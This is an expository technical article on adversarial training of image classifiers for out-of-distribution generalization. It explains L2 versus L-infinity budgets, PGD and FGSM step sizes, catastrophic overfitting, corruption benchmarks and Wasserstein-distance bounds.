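# Choosing the perturbation norm and radius in adversarial training for domain shift

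## What do the norm, the radius and the step size control?

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, to inputs that an algorithm has altered slightly to make the model err. Computer scientists developed it as a defence against such alterations, which can mislead an otherwise accurate network. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a pig that a network labels an airliner after someone has added noise too faint for a person to see. Researchers have since asked whether the same training also helps with images that nobody has tampered with but that differ from the training data because of, say, fog or a new camera site. Accuracy on such images is called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

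Adversarial training requires choosing a norm, which measures the size of a perturbation; a radius, which limits that size; and a step size, which sets how far the algorithm moves at each step of its search for a damaging perturbation.

### The training objective

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the model parameters with the lowest average loss on the training examples:

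$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training input, which for an image is a list of $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and $y_i$ is its correct label. The model's parameters are $\theta$, and $N$ is the number of examples. The loss $L$ grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form by placing a second optimization inside the first. For a finite training set it reads:

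$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\delta_i \in \Delta_i} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

The perturbation $\delta_i$ is a list of $d$ numbers to add to the pixels of $x_i$, and the set $\Delta_i$ contains every perturbation allowed for that image. The inner maximization looks for the allowed perturbation that most increases the current model's loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the parameters to make that worst-case loss small. In practice, for each batch of images, the algorithm holds the parameters fixed while it searches for harmful perturbations, then updates the parameters as though the perturbed images were the data. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure for smooth functions. Neural networks do not meet its conditions exactly, but Mądry and colleagues found that the procedure still lowers the adversarial loss steadily.

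Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, write the perturbation set out in full:

$$\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \;\; x + \delta \in [0,1]^d\}$$

The exponent $p$ sets the norm and is 2 or infinity in nearly all of this work, and $\varepsilon$ is the radius. The second condition keeps the result a valid image. With a radius of zero, no perturbation is allowed and the objective reduces to ERM. The step size is not in these formulas because it is a parameter of the algorithm that searches for the maximum. It affects how well that algorithm solves the problem defined by the norm and radius.

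### Two norms on four pixels

For an image of four grey pixels, the L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel, up or down. The L2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Suppose one perturbation brightens every pixel of a four-pixel image by 0.1, which we write as (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Its L-infinity norm is 0.1 and its L2 norm is √0.04, or 0.2. Another perturbation, (0.2, 0, 0, 0), brightens only the first pixel, and both of its norms are 0.2. An L2 radius of 0.2 therefore allows both perturbations, but an L-infinity radius of 0.1 allows only the first.

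An L-infinity radius limits the change to each pixel separately, so the allowed images form a cube around the original. An L2 radius limits the combined change across all pixels, so the allowed images form a ball, and a large change in one place leaves less room for change elsewhere. A radius can therefore be interpreted only if the norm is known, and the conversion between L-infinity and L2 radii depends on the number of pixels.

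### One step of projected gradient descent

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, $g$, which gives for each pixel the direction and the rate at which a small change raises the loss. It then moves the perturbation some distance in a direction derived from $g$ and, if the result has left the perturbation set, brings it back:

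$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\Delta\left[\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\, s(g)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\Pi_\Delta$ is the projection back into the set, and $s(g)$ is the direction of the step. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the method increases the loss. The direction depends on the norm because the best step raises the loss most for a given length, and the norm defines length. Under L2, the direction is the gradient divided by its L2 norm. Under L-infinity, each pixel can move by the full amount regardless of how far the others move, so the best step moves every pixel by that amount, and only the sign of each pixel's gradient matters.

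Let the four pixels be (0.50, 0.95, 0.30, 0.60) and the gradient (2, 4, −2, 1), whose L2 norm is 5.

For L2, suppose the radius is 0.2, the step size is 0.1, and earlier steps have brought the perturbation to (0.06, 0.12, −0.06, 0.03), which has length 0.15. The normalized gradient is (0.4, 0.8, −0.4, 0.2), so the step adds (0.04, 0.08, −0.04, 0.02). The sum has length 0.25, which exceeds the radius, so projection multiplies every entry by 0.2/0.25 and yields (0.08, 0.16, −0.08, 0.04). Adding this to the image would put the second pixel at 1.11, above the maximum of 1, so the algorithm clips it to 1. The pixels are now (0.58, 1.00, 0.22, 0.64). Clipping has shortened the perturbation to 0.13, well below the radius of 0.2.

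In the L-infinity example, the radius is 0.1, the step size is 0.04, and the perturbation is currently (0.08, 0.02, −0.08, 0.08). The signs of the gradient are (+, +, −, +), so the step leads to (0.12, 0.06, −0.12, 0.12). Projection treats each pixel separately, cutting the first, third and fourth entries back to 0.1 in size and leaving the second unchanged. The second pixel again exceeds white, at 1.01, and clipping gives (0.60, 1.00, 0.20, 0.70). The fourth pixel has moved as far as the first although the loss was only half as sensitive to it, whereas in the L2 case it moved half as far.

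Changing the norm changes both the shape of the set of allowed perturbations and the direction of each step. Software usually controls both with one setting. In the robustness library, for example, choosing L2 for the "constraint" setting makes the code treat the radius as an L2 limit and take L2-normalized steps, as the library's tutorial *Input manipulation with pre-trained models* explains.

### Step size and the one-step methods

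Each step has length $\alpha$, so a search that starts from the unperturbed image can move at most $T\alpha$ in $T$ steps. If $T\alpha$ is smaller than the radius, the search never reaches the outer part of the perturbation set, and the effective radius is smaller than the stated one. Mądry and colleagues used settings where $T\alpha$ exceeds the radius. On MNIST (handwritten digits), they trained with an L-infinity radius of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01, which gives $T\alpha = 0.4$. On CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), they used a radius of 8 on a 0 to 255 pixel scale (written as 8/255 in later papers) and 7 steps of 2, which gives $T\alpha = 14$. They also started each search at a random point in the set. If the step size is very large, nearly every step overshoots, and the perturbation jumps between parts of the boundary without settling on a maximum.

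Two methods reduce computation by taking a single step from the unperturbed image. The step size equals the radius, so it is not a separate choice. The fast gradient method (FGM) uses the L2 direction, $\delta = \varepsilon\, g/\|g\|_2$, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the L-infinity direction, $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. Before clipping, both perturbations are on the boundary of the allowed set. Kireev and colleagues estimate that training with these methods takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

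The shortcut relies on the gradient at the original image to predict the loss at the edge of the set. At large radii, this prediction is often poor. The model may then learn to resist the one-step perturbation while staying vulnerable to PGD, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. The 2018 lecture notes advise strongly against FGSM for this reason. At small radii, the loss is close to linear across the whole set, so the objection is much weaker. Kireev and colleagues cite earlier work in which one-step training did as well as PGD when the radius was small enough.

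### Domains, and perturbations that a domain shares

A domain is a set of data from one joint distribution of inputs and labels, such as the scans from one hospital. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (Alhamoud, Hammoud et al., 2022) sets out the usual assumptions of domain generalization. The learner has several source domains with different distributions, and the target domain has another, though the kind of input and the possible labels stay the same. The learner sees no target data during training and may not fine-tune on it afterwards, which separates this setting from transfer learning. This also makes tuning a radius awkward, because the target data are unavailable. ERM in this setting trains on the pooled source domains.

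With several domains to hand, there is a choice about what a perturbation belongs to. The objective above is sample-wise: each image gets its own perturbation. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proposed a domain-wise version, in which all the images of a training domain $e$ receive the same perturbation $\delta_e$:

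$$\min_\theta \sum_{e} \; \max_{\|\delta_e\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_e}\, L(\theta, x + \delta_e, y)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the domain's distribution $D_e$. The maximum is now outside that average, so it selects the perturbation that most increases the average loss over the domain. If every domain held a single image, the method would reduce to sample-wise training.

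Here the step size instead controls how quickly the shared perturbation $\delta_e$ follows the changing model. The algorithm of Xin and colleagues takes one gradient step on $\delta_e$ per batch and carries the result over to the next batch, so the perturbation develops throughout training.

### Corruptions, new domains and broken correlations

Test data can depart from training data in several ways, and there is no reason to expect one budget to suit them all.

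Common corruptions are the damage that images pick up in ordinary use. A photograph of a dog taken through fog still shows the dog, with less contrast. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the standard tests in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of synthetic noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C is the counterpart for the 32-by-32-pixel images of CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Dietterich intend both for testing only and discourage training on the same corruptions.

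For other shifts the common vocabulary comes from Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*. They separate the features that determine the label, such as the shape of an aeroplane, from those that do not, such as its colour. Let $z$ be a value of the second kind of feature, with density $p(z)$ in training and $q(z)$ at test time. Diversity shift comes from the set $\mathcal{S}$ of values that occur in only one of the two. Correlation shift comes from the set $\mathcal{T}$ of values that occur in both but go with different labels:

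$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\,|\,z)-q(y\,|\,z)|\,dz$$

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to feature values that are rare in either distribution.

A classifier trained on photographs and tested on pencil sketches faces diversity shift, because the texture of a sketch never occurred in training. PACS tests this case with 9,991 images of seven classes in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Terra Incognita contains pictures of wild animals taken by automatic cameras, and its test images come from a location absent from training. Ye and colleagues estimate a diversity shift of 0.81 for PACS and 0.92 for Terra Incognita, and a correlation shift of 0.00 for both. Common corruptions also introduce unfamiliar feature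 values, and Xin and colleagues name noise and blurring as examples of diversity shift.

Correlation shift can occur without new features in the test data. In Colored MNIST, the digits fall into two classes and are coloured red or green. Colour predicts the class well in training, but the link reverses at test time. Colour is therefore a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training but not in every test distribution. NICO has the same kind of shift in real photographs of animals and vehicles. In the version that Ye and colleagues assembled, the training animals appear mostly in forests and on grass and the vehicles mostly on snow and beaches, and the test set swaps these backgrounds. Colored MNIST has an estimated correlation shift of 0.55 and no diversity shift. The estimates for NICO are 0.24 for correlation and 0.11 for diversity, so a gain on NICO need not come entirely from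 ignoring the misleading background.

### Why a defence radius may be the wrong radius

Someone who trains a model as a defence starts from the attacker. Mądry and colleagues choose the perturbation set to capture which images look alike to a person, and they judge the model by its accuracy under the strongest attack they can mount. By that measure a larger radius gives a broader guarantee, up to the point where a perturbation can change what the image shows. (They point out that an attacker who may move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey.)

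OOD accuracy involves no attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over the corruptions that actually occur, and contrast it with the worst case over small changes tailored to the classifier. Common corruptions also move an image very far from the original in L2 or L-infinity distance, as Kireev and colleagues note, so enlarging the perturbation set until it covers them is unrealistic. If adversarial training helps with a corruption such as fog, it must do so indirectly, by changing which features the model relies on.

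A larger radius also tends to reduce accuracy on clean images, and Kireev and colleagues argue that accuracy on corrupted images then falls too. The best radius for OOD accuracy is the one where the indirect benefit most exceeds this loss of accuracy, which can be well below the radius that gives the most robust model. It could also be zero, if the perturbations damage the features that carry over to the new data. Many earlier evaluations of adversarial training on corrupted images did not look for this radius. According to Kireev and colleagues, they used publicly available robust models and kept the radius the defenders had set.

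## How does an L2 budget compare with an L-infinity budget?

An L2 radius of 0.1 is a far smaller budget than an L-infinity radius of 0.1. If an attack spreads its change evenly over a 32-by-32 colour image, it can move each value by less than half a grey level on the 0 to 255 scale under the L2 radius, but by 25 levels under the L-infinity radius. An experiment that compares the norms at equal radii therefore mostly compares a small budget with a large one.

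### Converting one radius into the other

Let $d$ be the number of values in an image, counting the three colour channels separately. The largest squared entry of a perturbation cannot exceed the sum of all the squared entries, and that sum cannot exceed $d$ times the largest. Taking square roots gives

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

and, writing $B_p(\varepsilon)$ for the set of perturbations whose $p$-norm is at most $\varepsilon$,

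$$B_2(\varepsilon) \subset B_\infty(\varepsilon) \subset B_2(\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon).$$

The largest L2 ball that fits inside the L-infinity cube touches it at the centres of its faces, and the smallest ball that contains the cube passes through its corners. For an L2 radius between these two, neither set contains the other. The L2 budget then allows a larger change to any single value, but the L-infinity budget allows moderate changes to all values at once that would exceed the L2 radius. No choice of radius makes the two budgets identical, so the designer has to decide which property to match.

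One option is to set $\varepsilon_2 = \sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon_\infty$, so that the L2 ball just reaches the corners of the L-infinity cube. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses this rule with the aim of comparing the two norms fairly. The rule gives one-step perturbations the same L2 length under both norms, because an FGSM step normally lands on a corner of the cube. But it also favours L2, because the L2 ball then contains the whole cube and a large region outside it.

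Equal volume gives a smaller radius. The cube has volume $(2\varepsilon_\infty)^d$ and the ball has volume $\pi^{d/2}\varepsilon_2^d/\Gamma(d/2+1)$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. Setting the two equal and applying Stirling's approximation for large $d$ gives

$$\varepsilon_2 = \frac{2\,\Gamma(d/2+1)^{1/d}}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\varepsilon_\infty \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi e}}\,\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon_\infty \;\approx\; 0.48\,\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon_\infty.$$

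A third rule, $\varepsilon_2 = \sqrt{d/\pi}\,\varepsilon_\infty$, is used in the literature to approximate equal volume. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) takes it from earlier work by Wong and colleagues and describes the volumes as roughly the same. The rule gives a radius about one-sixth larger than the equal-volume radius, which in 3,072 dimensions makes the volume of the $L_2$ ball about $10^{203}$ times that of the $L_\infty$ cube. The rule is therefore better understood as a convention for choosing radii than as a statement about volume.

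| Images | $d$ | L-infinity radius | L2 radius, equal volume | L2 radius, $\sqrt{d/\pi}$ rule | L2 radius, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32 by 32) | 3,072 | 1/255 | 0.105 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 (32 by 32) | 3,072 | 8/255 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.74 |
| 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 1/255 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 1.52 |
| 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 8/255 | 5.89 | 6.87 | 12.17 |

All three L2 radii are seven times larger for the bigger images, which have 49 times as many values. If we enlarge a CIFAR-10 image and its perturbation to 224 by 224 by repeating each pixel in a 7-by-7 block, the perturbation looks the same and keeps its L-infinity norm, but its L2 norm grows sevenfold. An L2 radius copied from CIFAR-10 is therefore a much tighter limit on full-sized photographs.

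Published radii often don't match any of these conversions. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 models at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and, in a separate experiment, at an L2 radius of 0.5. Every conversion above puts the L2 counterpart of 8/255 at 0.84 or more. With the same network design, the L-infinity model classified 48.6% of images correctly under attack and the L2 model 53.7%. Those attacks differed in size as well as norm, so the higher figure is not evidence in favour of L2.

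The norm and radius do not determine how much of the budget an attack uses. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) attacked small networks trained on MNIST. At the same nominal radius, an undefended network lost 23.2 percentage points of accuracy under FGSM but only 5.5 under an attack they label L-infinity. Both attacks limit each pixel's change to the same radius, but the L-infinity attack divides the gradient by its largest entry instead of taking signs, so only the most sensitive pixel moves the full distance. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that attacks with equal radii were not equally difficult for their models, and they suggest matching attacks on the size of the perturbation actually applied.

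### The gradient penalty behind each norm

Volume and length describe the perturbation set, but training responds to the loss. For a small perturbation the loss is nearly linear in the pixel values:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top \delta,$$

where $g$ is again the input gradient. The best L2 perturbation, which points along $g$, adds $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$ to the loss. The best L-infinity perturbation, which follows the signs of $g$, adds $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, where the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries. A lemma in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) covers all the norms together:

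$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|g\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1.$$

At small radii, adversarial training with a $p$-norm budget is close to ordinary training with an added penalty on the $q$-norm of the input gradient, where the $q$-norm is the dual of the $p$-norm. The radius sets the weight of the penalty.

If the loss gradient over four pixels is (9, 3, 3, 1), its L2 norm is 10 and its L1 norm is 16. An L-infinity attack of radius 0.1 adds (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and raises the linearized loss by 1.6. The corner rule gives an L2 radius of 0.2. At that radius, the L2 attack adds (0.18, 0.06, 0.06, 0.02) and raises the linearized loss by 2.0. The L2 attack changes the most sensitive pixel nine times as much as the least sensitive one, while the L-infinity attack changes all four equally.

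The derivative of each penalty with respect to $g$ is the corresponding perturbation. For the L2 penalty, $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, the derivative is largest for the largest entries of $g$, so L2 training pushes hardest against the largest sensitivities. For the L-infinity penalty, $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, the derivative has size $\varepsilon$ for every nonzero entry, so L-infinity training pushes just as hard against weak sensitivities and can drive them to zero. For example, the gradients (10, 0, 0, 0), (9, 3, 3, 1) and (5, 5, 5, 5) all have an L2 norm of 10, so L2 training penalizes them equally. Their L1 norms are 10, 16 and 20, so L-infinity training penalizes a model that depends on one pixel less than a model with the same L2 norm that depends equally on all four. Whether this helps on shifted data depends on which pixels hold the evidence that carries over.

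*On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) concludes that the L-infinity attack smooths the model most, because a vector's L1 norm is never smaller than its L2 norm. This ranking assumes equal radii. It reverses under the corner rule, because $\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2$ is never smaller than $\|g\|_1$, and the L2 penalty is larger in the four-pixel example.

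A conversion based on the loss would equate the two penalties:

$$\varepsilon_2 = \varepsilon_\infty\,\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}.$$

For the gradient (9, 3, 3, 1), an L-infinity radius of 0.1 corresponds to an L2 radius of 0.16. If the entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient followed a bell curve centred on zero, the ratio of the L2 radius to the L-infinity radius would be about $0.80\sqrt{d}$, and an L-infinity radius of 1/255 would correspond to an L2 radius of roughly 0.17. A gradient concentrated on a few pixels gives a smaller L2 radius. Since the ratio differs between images and changes as the model learns, no fixed pair of radii keeps the penalties equal throughout training. It makes more sense to tune each norm over its own range of radii, with a conversion as the starting point.

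### Where the linear approximation fails

The first term the approximation omits is the curvature term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If no direction has curvature above $\lambda$ in absolute value, this term is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\varepsilon^2$ for an L2 radius and $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda d\varepsilon^2$ for an L-infinity radius. Raising the radius from 1/255 to 8/255 multiplies the gradient penalty by 8 and the bound on the curvature term by 64. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) bounds the approximation error in the L2 case and treats the approximation as good only for small perturbations.

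Curvature is not the only problem. Where the gradient is almost zero, the linear formula predicts almost no damage, although the loss may rise steeply a short distance away. The formula also ignores the clipping of pixel values. (For a linear classifier with weights $w$, curvature is absent from the score, and before clipping the worst-case fall in the score is exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ or $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ at any radius.)

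*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) found in experiments that the linear term explains much of how real networks respond to attack. Penalizing the gradient directly protected models even against multi-step attacks, and PGD training gave curves very similar to those from one-step training. Measured vulnerability also closely followed the average L1 norm of the gradient. These results support interpreting adversarial training as a gradient penalty, provided that the loss stays fairly smooth inside the perturbation set, a condition that one-step training can break.

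### Step size as part of the budget

The radius in these formulas is the distance an attack actually covers, which can be less than the nominal radius if $T\alpha$ is small. The attack covers the full $T\alpha$ only if successive steps agree in direction. For example, two L2 steps of 0.1 at right angles end just 0.14 from the start.

Step sizes also need converting between norms. Ten L2 steps of 0.01 move an image an L2 distance of at most 0.1, whereas a single L-infinity step of 0.01 that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of 0.55. A study that uses the same step size for both norms therefore gives the L-infinity attack much larger steps, even if it has converted the radii.

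Random starting points complicate the calculation because an attack with few steps may not reach the edge of its budget. Teymourian and colleagues trained one model with two PGD steps of 4/255 and another with ten steps of 2/255, both from random starts within an L-infinity radius of 8/255. If a pixel value's gradient keeps the same sign, ten steps can move it 20/255, more than the cube's full width of 16/255, so it always reaches the edge in the direction that increases the loss. Two steps can move it only 8/255, so a value that starts on the other side of its original value stops somewhere between the original value and that edge, and the average final displacement toward the edge is 6/255. On CIFAR-10, the two-step model scored 83.8% on clean images and 46.9% under a ten-step PGD attack, while the ten-step model scored 79.4% and 50.6%. The two-step model behaved like one trained with a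 smaller radius, but its search was also cruder, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

Other methods can exceed their nominal radius. N-FGSM, a one-step method, first adds random noise of up to twice the radius, then takes a full step without projecting the result back to within the radius. At a nominal 8/255, it can therefore change a pixel value by up to 24/255. Teymourian and colleagues' method, SORA, can also reach three times the nominal radius in its standard configuration.

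In their tuning runs on CIFAR-10, they held the nominal radius at 8/255 and raised SORA's maximum step from 1.5 to 2 and then 2.5 times the radius. Clean accuracy fell from 84.0% to 79.8% and then 75.9%, while accuracy under PGD rose from 45.7% to 48.7% and then 49.4%. A larger radius usually produces the same trade-off. Comparing published budgets therefore requires the step size, the number of steps, the starting noise and the projection rule as well as the radius.

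When a domain-wise perturbation carries over from batch to batch, $T$ is the total number of updates since training began. A small step size then makes the perturbation reach the boundary later, but may not prevent it from getting there.

### Catastrophic overfitting in one-step training

Plain FGSM always steps straight to the edge of the perturbation set, so the model trains only on points at that distance. Training can curve the loss surface so that the loss is low at those points but still high closer to the image. The gradient at the image then no longer leads to the worst perturbation, so each further update trains on points that are not the worst case.

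Teymourian and colleagues found this pattern in a CIFAR-10 model trained with FGSM at 8/255. The model correctly classified 91% of images under test perturbations of 5/255 along the FGSM direction, which is better than such models do on clean images, but only 38% at 3/255. A smaller step in the same kind of direction did much more damage, so the loss does not rise steadily with distance. PGD, which recomputes the gradient as it moves, cut accuracy at 3/255 to 0.2%.

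The L-infinity norm may be more prone to this failure because a sign step moves even insensitive pixels by the full amount. These pixels add little to the linear rise in loss, but they add to the curvature term, which can be negative and cancel the rise. Teymourian and colleagues use this argument to explain why it helps to leave the pixels with the weakest gradients unchanged, as the earlier method ZeroGrad does. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) also starts from the contrast between L2 and L-infinity training, and identifies concentration of the gradient on a few pixels as a basic mechanism of the failure. Its remedy is to adapt the norm during training according to how concentrated the gradient is.

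The failure depends strongly on the radius. Each cell in the following CIFAR-10 results from Teymourian and colleagues gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under ten-step PGD, in per cent. All four methods use one step and are designed to avoid the collapse. ATAS adapts the step size to each image's gradient, and MultiGrad changes only the pixels whose gradient has the same sign from several random starts.

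| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.6 / 61.5 | 87.3 / 41.9 | 86.9 / 12.1 | 83.9 / 8.9 |
| MultiGrad | 87.6 / 66.5 | 80.6 / 48.2 | 73.5 / 36.7 | 74.9 / 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 87.4 / 66.4 | 79.1 / 48.7 | 69.4 / 37.5 | 61.2 / 29.2 |
| SORA | 87.9 / 66.9 | 79.9 / 48.6 | 72.2 / 37.3 | 67.7 / 27.1 |

(The MultiGrad figure under attack at 8/255 comes from their main CIFAR-10 results. Their comparison by radius prints 43.3 there, which matches the method's score under a different attack.)

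The test attack appears to grow with the training radius, so some decline in robust accuracy is normal as the radius increases. MultiGrad's robust accuracy, however, collapsed from 36.7% to zero, while its average clean accuracy rose slightly. N-FGSM did not collapse at 16/255 and was more robust there than SORA, but its clean accuracy was more than six points lower. Plain FGSM had already failed at 8/255, with 83.8% accuracy on clean images and 0.01% under PGD.

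SORA tries to prevent the collapse by shortening the step when the surface bends. Let $g$ be the gradient before the step, $p$ its signs, and $g'$ the gradient after the step. The method keeps a running average $v$ of $p^\top g'/\|g\|_1$, which equals 1 if the gradient has not changed, and sets the largest step for the next batch to

$$\alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max},\; \frac{0.02}{1-v}\right),$$

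or simply to $\alpha_{\max}$ if $v$ is 1 or more. Each value then moves by a random fraction of $\alpha^*$. At a radius of 8/255 the cap is 16/255, or 0.063, and the method starts shortening its steps when $v$ drops below about 0.68.

On CIFAR-10 it used the maximum step almost throughout. On PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue, removing the adjustment cut accuracy under PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random fractions barely changed the result. Variable step lengths are central to Teymourian and colleagues' explanation, but most of the benefit in this test came from choosing the length well.

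The radius at which FGSM training collapses depends on the network. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, FGSM with a random start kept 47.2% accuracy under PGD with one network design but only 0.06% with a wider one. N-FGSM does better even though it doesn't project the noisy perturbation back into the L-infinity cube. This doesn't fit the long-held explanation that randomness helps because the projection shortens the perturbation on average.

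These results all measure accuracy on clean or attacked images, not OOD accuracy, but they still affect how to read a sweep over radii. If one-step training collapses partway through the sweep, a drop in OOD accuracy beyond that point may come from the failed search rather than the larger radius. Clean accuracy does not reliably reveal a collapse. Teymourian and colleagues state that the collapse leaves clean accuracy intact, as it roughly did on CIFAR-10, but in their PathMNIST results plain FGSM scored 36.5% on clean images, compared with 88.2% for ordinary training. A short PGD attack on held-out source images at each radius would reveal the collapse. Collapse is least likely at radii well below 8/255, where Kireev and colleagues found their best results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

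## Why can a small budget help against a much larger shift?

On CIFAR-10, Kireev and colleagues got their best results on corrupted images from L2 adversarial training with a radius of 0.1. The corruptions are far larger than that radius. The table gives the average L2 distance they measured between a clean image and its corrupted copy at each of the five severities in CIFAR-10-C.

| Corruption | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
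|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 2.19 | 3.26 | 4.31 | 4.83 | 5.34 |
| Shot noise | 1.67 | 2.35 | 3.68 | 4.22 | 5.13 |
| Impulse noise | 3.08 | 4.37 | 5.35 | 6.92 | 8.20 |
| Defocus blur | 0.43 | 1.06 | 1.61 | 2.09 | 2.98 |
| Glass blur | 4.70 | 4.64 | 4.27 | 6.73 | 6.28 |
| Motion blur | 2.40 | 3.51 | 4.33 | 4.32 | 4.97 |
| Zoom blur | 3.04 | 3.56 | 4.20 | 4.83 | 5.40 |
| Snow | 2.92 | 5.83 | 6.60 | 9.10 | 12.17 |
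| Frost | 6.86 | 10.14 | 11.39 | 10.45 | 10.26 |
| Fog | 2.81 | 5.54 | 7.18 | 8.45 | 10.20 |
| Brightness | 2.26 | 4.59 | 6.85 | 9.01 | 12.95 |
| Contrast | 2.80 | 5.60 | 6.71 | 7.83 | 9.51 |
| Elastic distortion | 7.37 | 6.79 | 6.11 | 5.67 | 4.76 |
| Pixelation | 1.25 | 1.77 | 1.97 | 2.48 | 3.04 |
| JPEG compression | 1.59 | 1.95 | 2.07 | 2.20 | 2.38 |

Only the mildest defocus blur lies within ten times the training radius. The strongest brightness change is 130 times the radius, enough to move every pixel value by 60 grey levels if spread evenly. Resistance to attacks extends little beyond the training radius, as Kireev and colleagues note, so it does not cover shifts this large.

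L2 distance also poorly predicts how much a corruption harms a model's accuracy. Elastic distortion changes images less in L2 distance as its severity rises, and fog lowers accuracy much more than a brightness change of similar L2 size. Explaining why a small radius can help probably requires considering the direction of a change as well as its length.

### Measuring a shift with Wasserstein distance

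One account treats the shift as a movement of the whole data distribution and measures it with the Wasserstein distance. Imagine pairing every image in the old distribution with one in the new distribution, and choosing the pairing that keeps the paired images as close together as possible. The L2 version takes the root mean square of the distances within the pairs:

$$W_2(P,Q) = \left(\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim\pi}\,\|u-v\|_2^2\right)^{1/2}$$

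Here $\pi$ is a pairing of images $u$ from $P$ with images $v$ from $Q$. The L-infinity version, $W_\infty$, replaces the average with the largest pixel change in any pair. If a shift leaves 99 of every 100 images unchanged and moves the other one an L2 distance of 1, then $W_2$ is at most 0.1, because the unchanged images lower the average. They don't lower $W_\infty$ in this way.

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, use these distances to connect adversarial training with OOD accuracy. For L-infinity, the connection is an identity. Let $P_0$ be the training distribution and $R_P$ the model's average loss on a distribution $P$. Then

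$$\max_{P:\;W_\infty(P_0,P)\le\varepsilon} R_P \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_0}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta)\right].$$

The right-hand side is the adversarial training objective, averaged over the distribution instead of a finite training set. The left-hand side is the highest average loss over all shifts that change no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$. The two are equal because the worst such shift changes each image to the allowed version with the highest loss.

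No such identity holds for L2, because $W_2$ limits only the average movement, so a few images may move a long way if the others stay put. But if the average movement is $r$, then by Markov's inequality at most a fraction $\kappa$ of the images can move further than $r/\kappa$. Yi and colleagues therefore require robustness over a radius proportional to $r/\kappa$, and assume the maximum possible loss for the images that move further.

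Their two bounds limit the loss on every distribution within a distance $r$ of the training distribution. The L-infinity bound is

$$R_P \;\le\; R_n + \kappa + M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2D/r^2+1}\log 2 + 2\log(1/\eta)}{n}}$$

and the L2 bound is

$$R_P \;\le\; R_n + (M+1)\kappa + M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2\kappa^2D/r^2+1}\log 2 + 2\log(1/\eta)}{n}}.$$

Here $R_n$ is the average loss on the $n$ clean training images, $d$ is the number of values in an image, and $D$ is the largest L1 distance between two images that can occur. Each bound holds with probability at least $1-\eta$.

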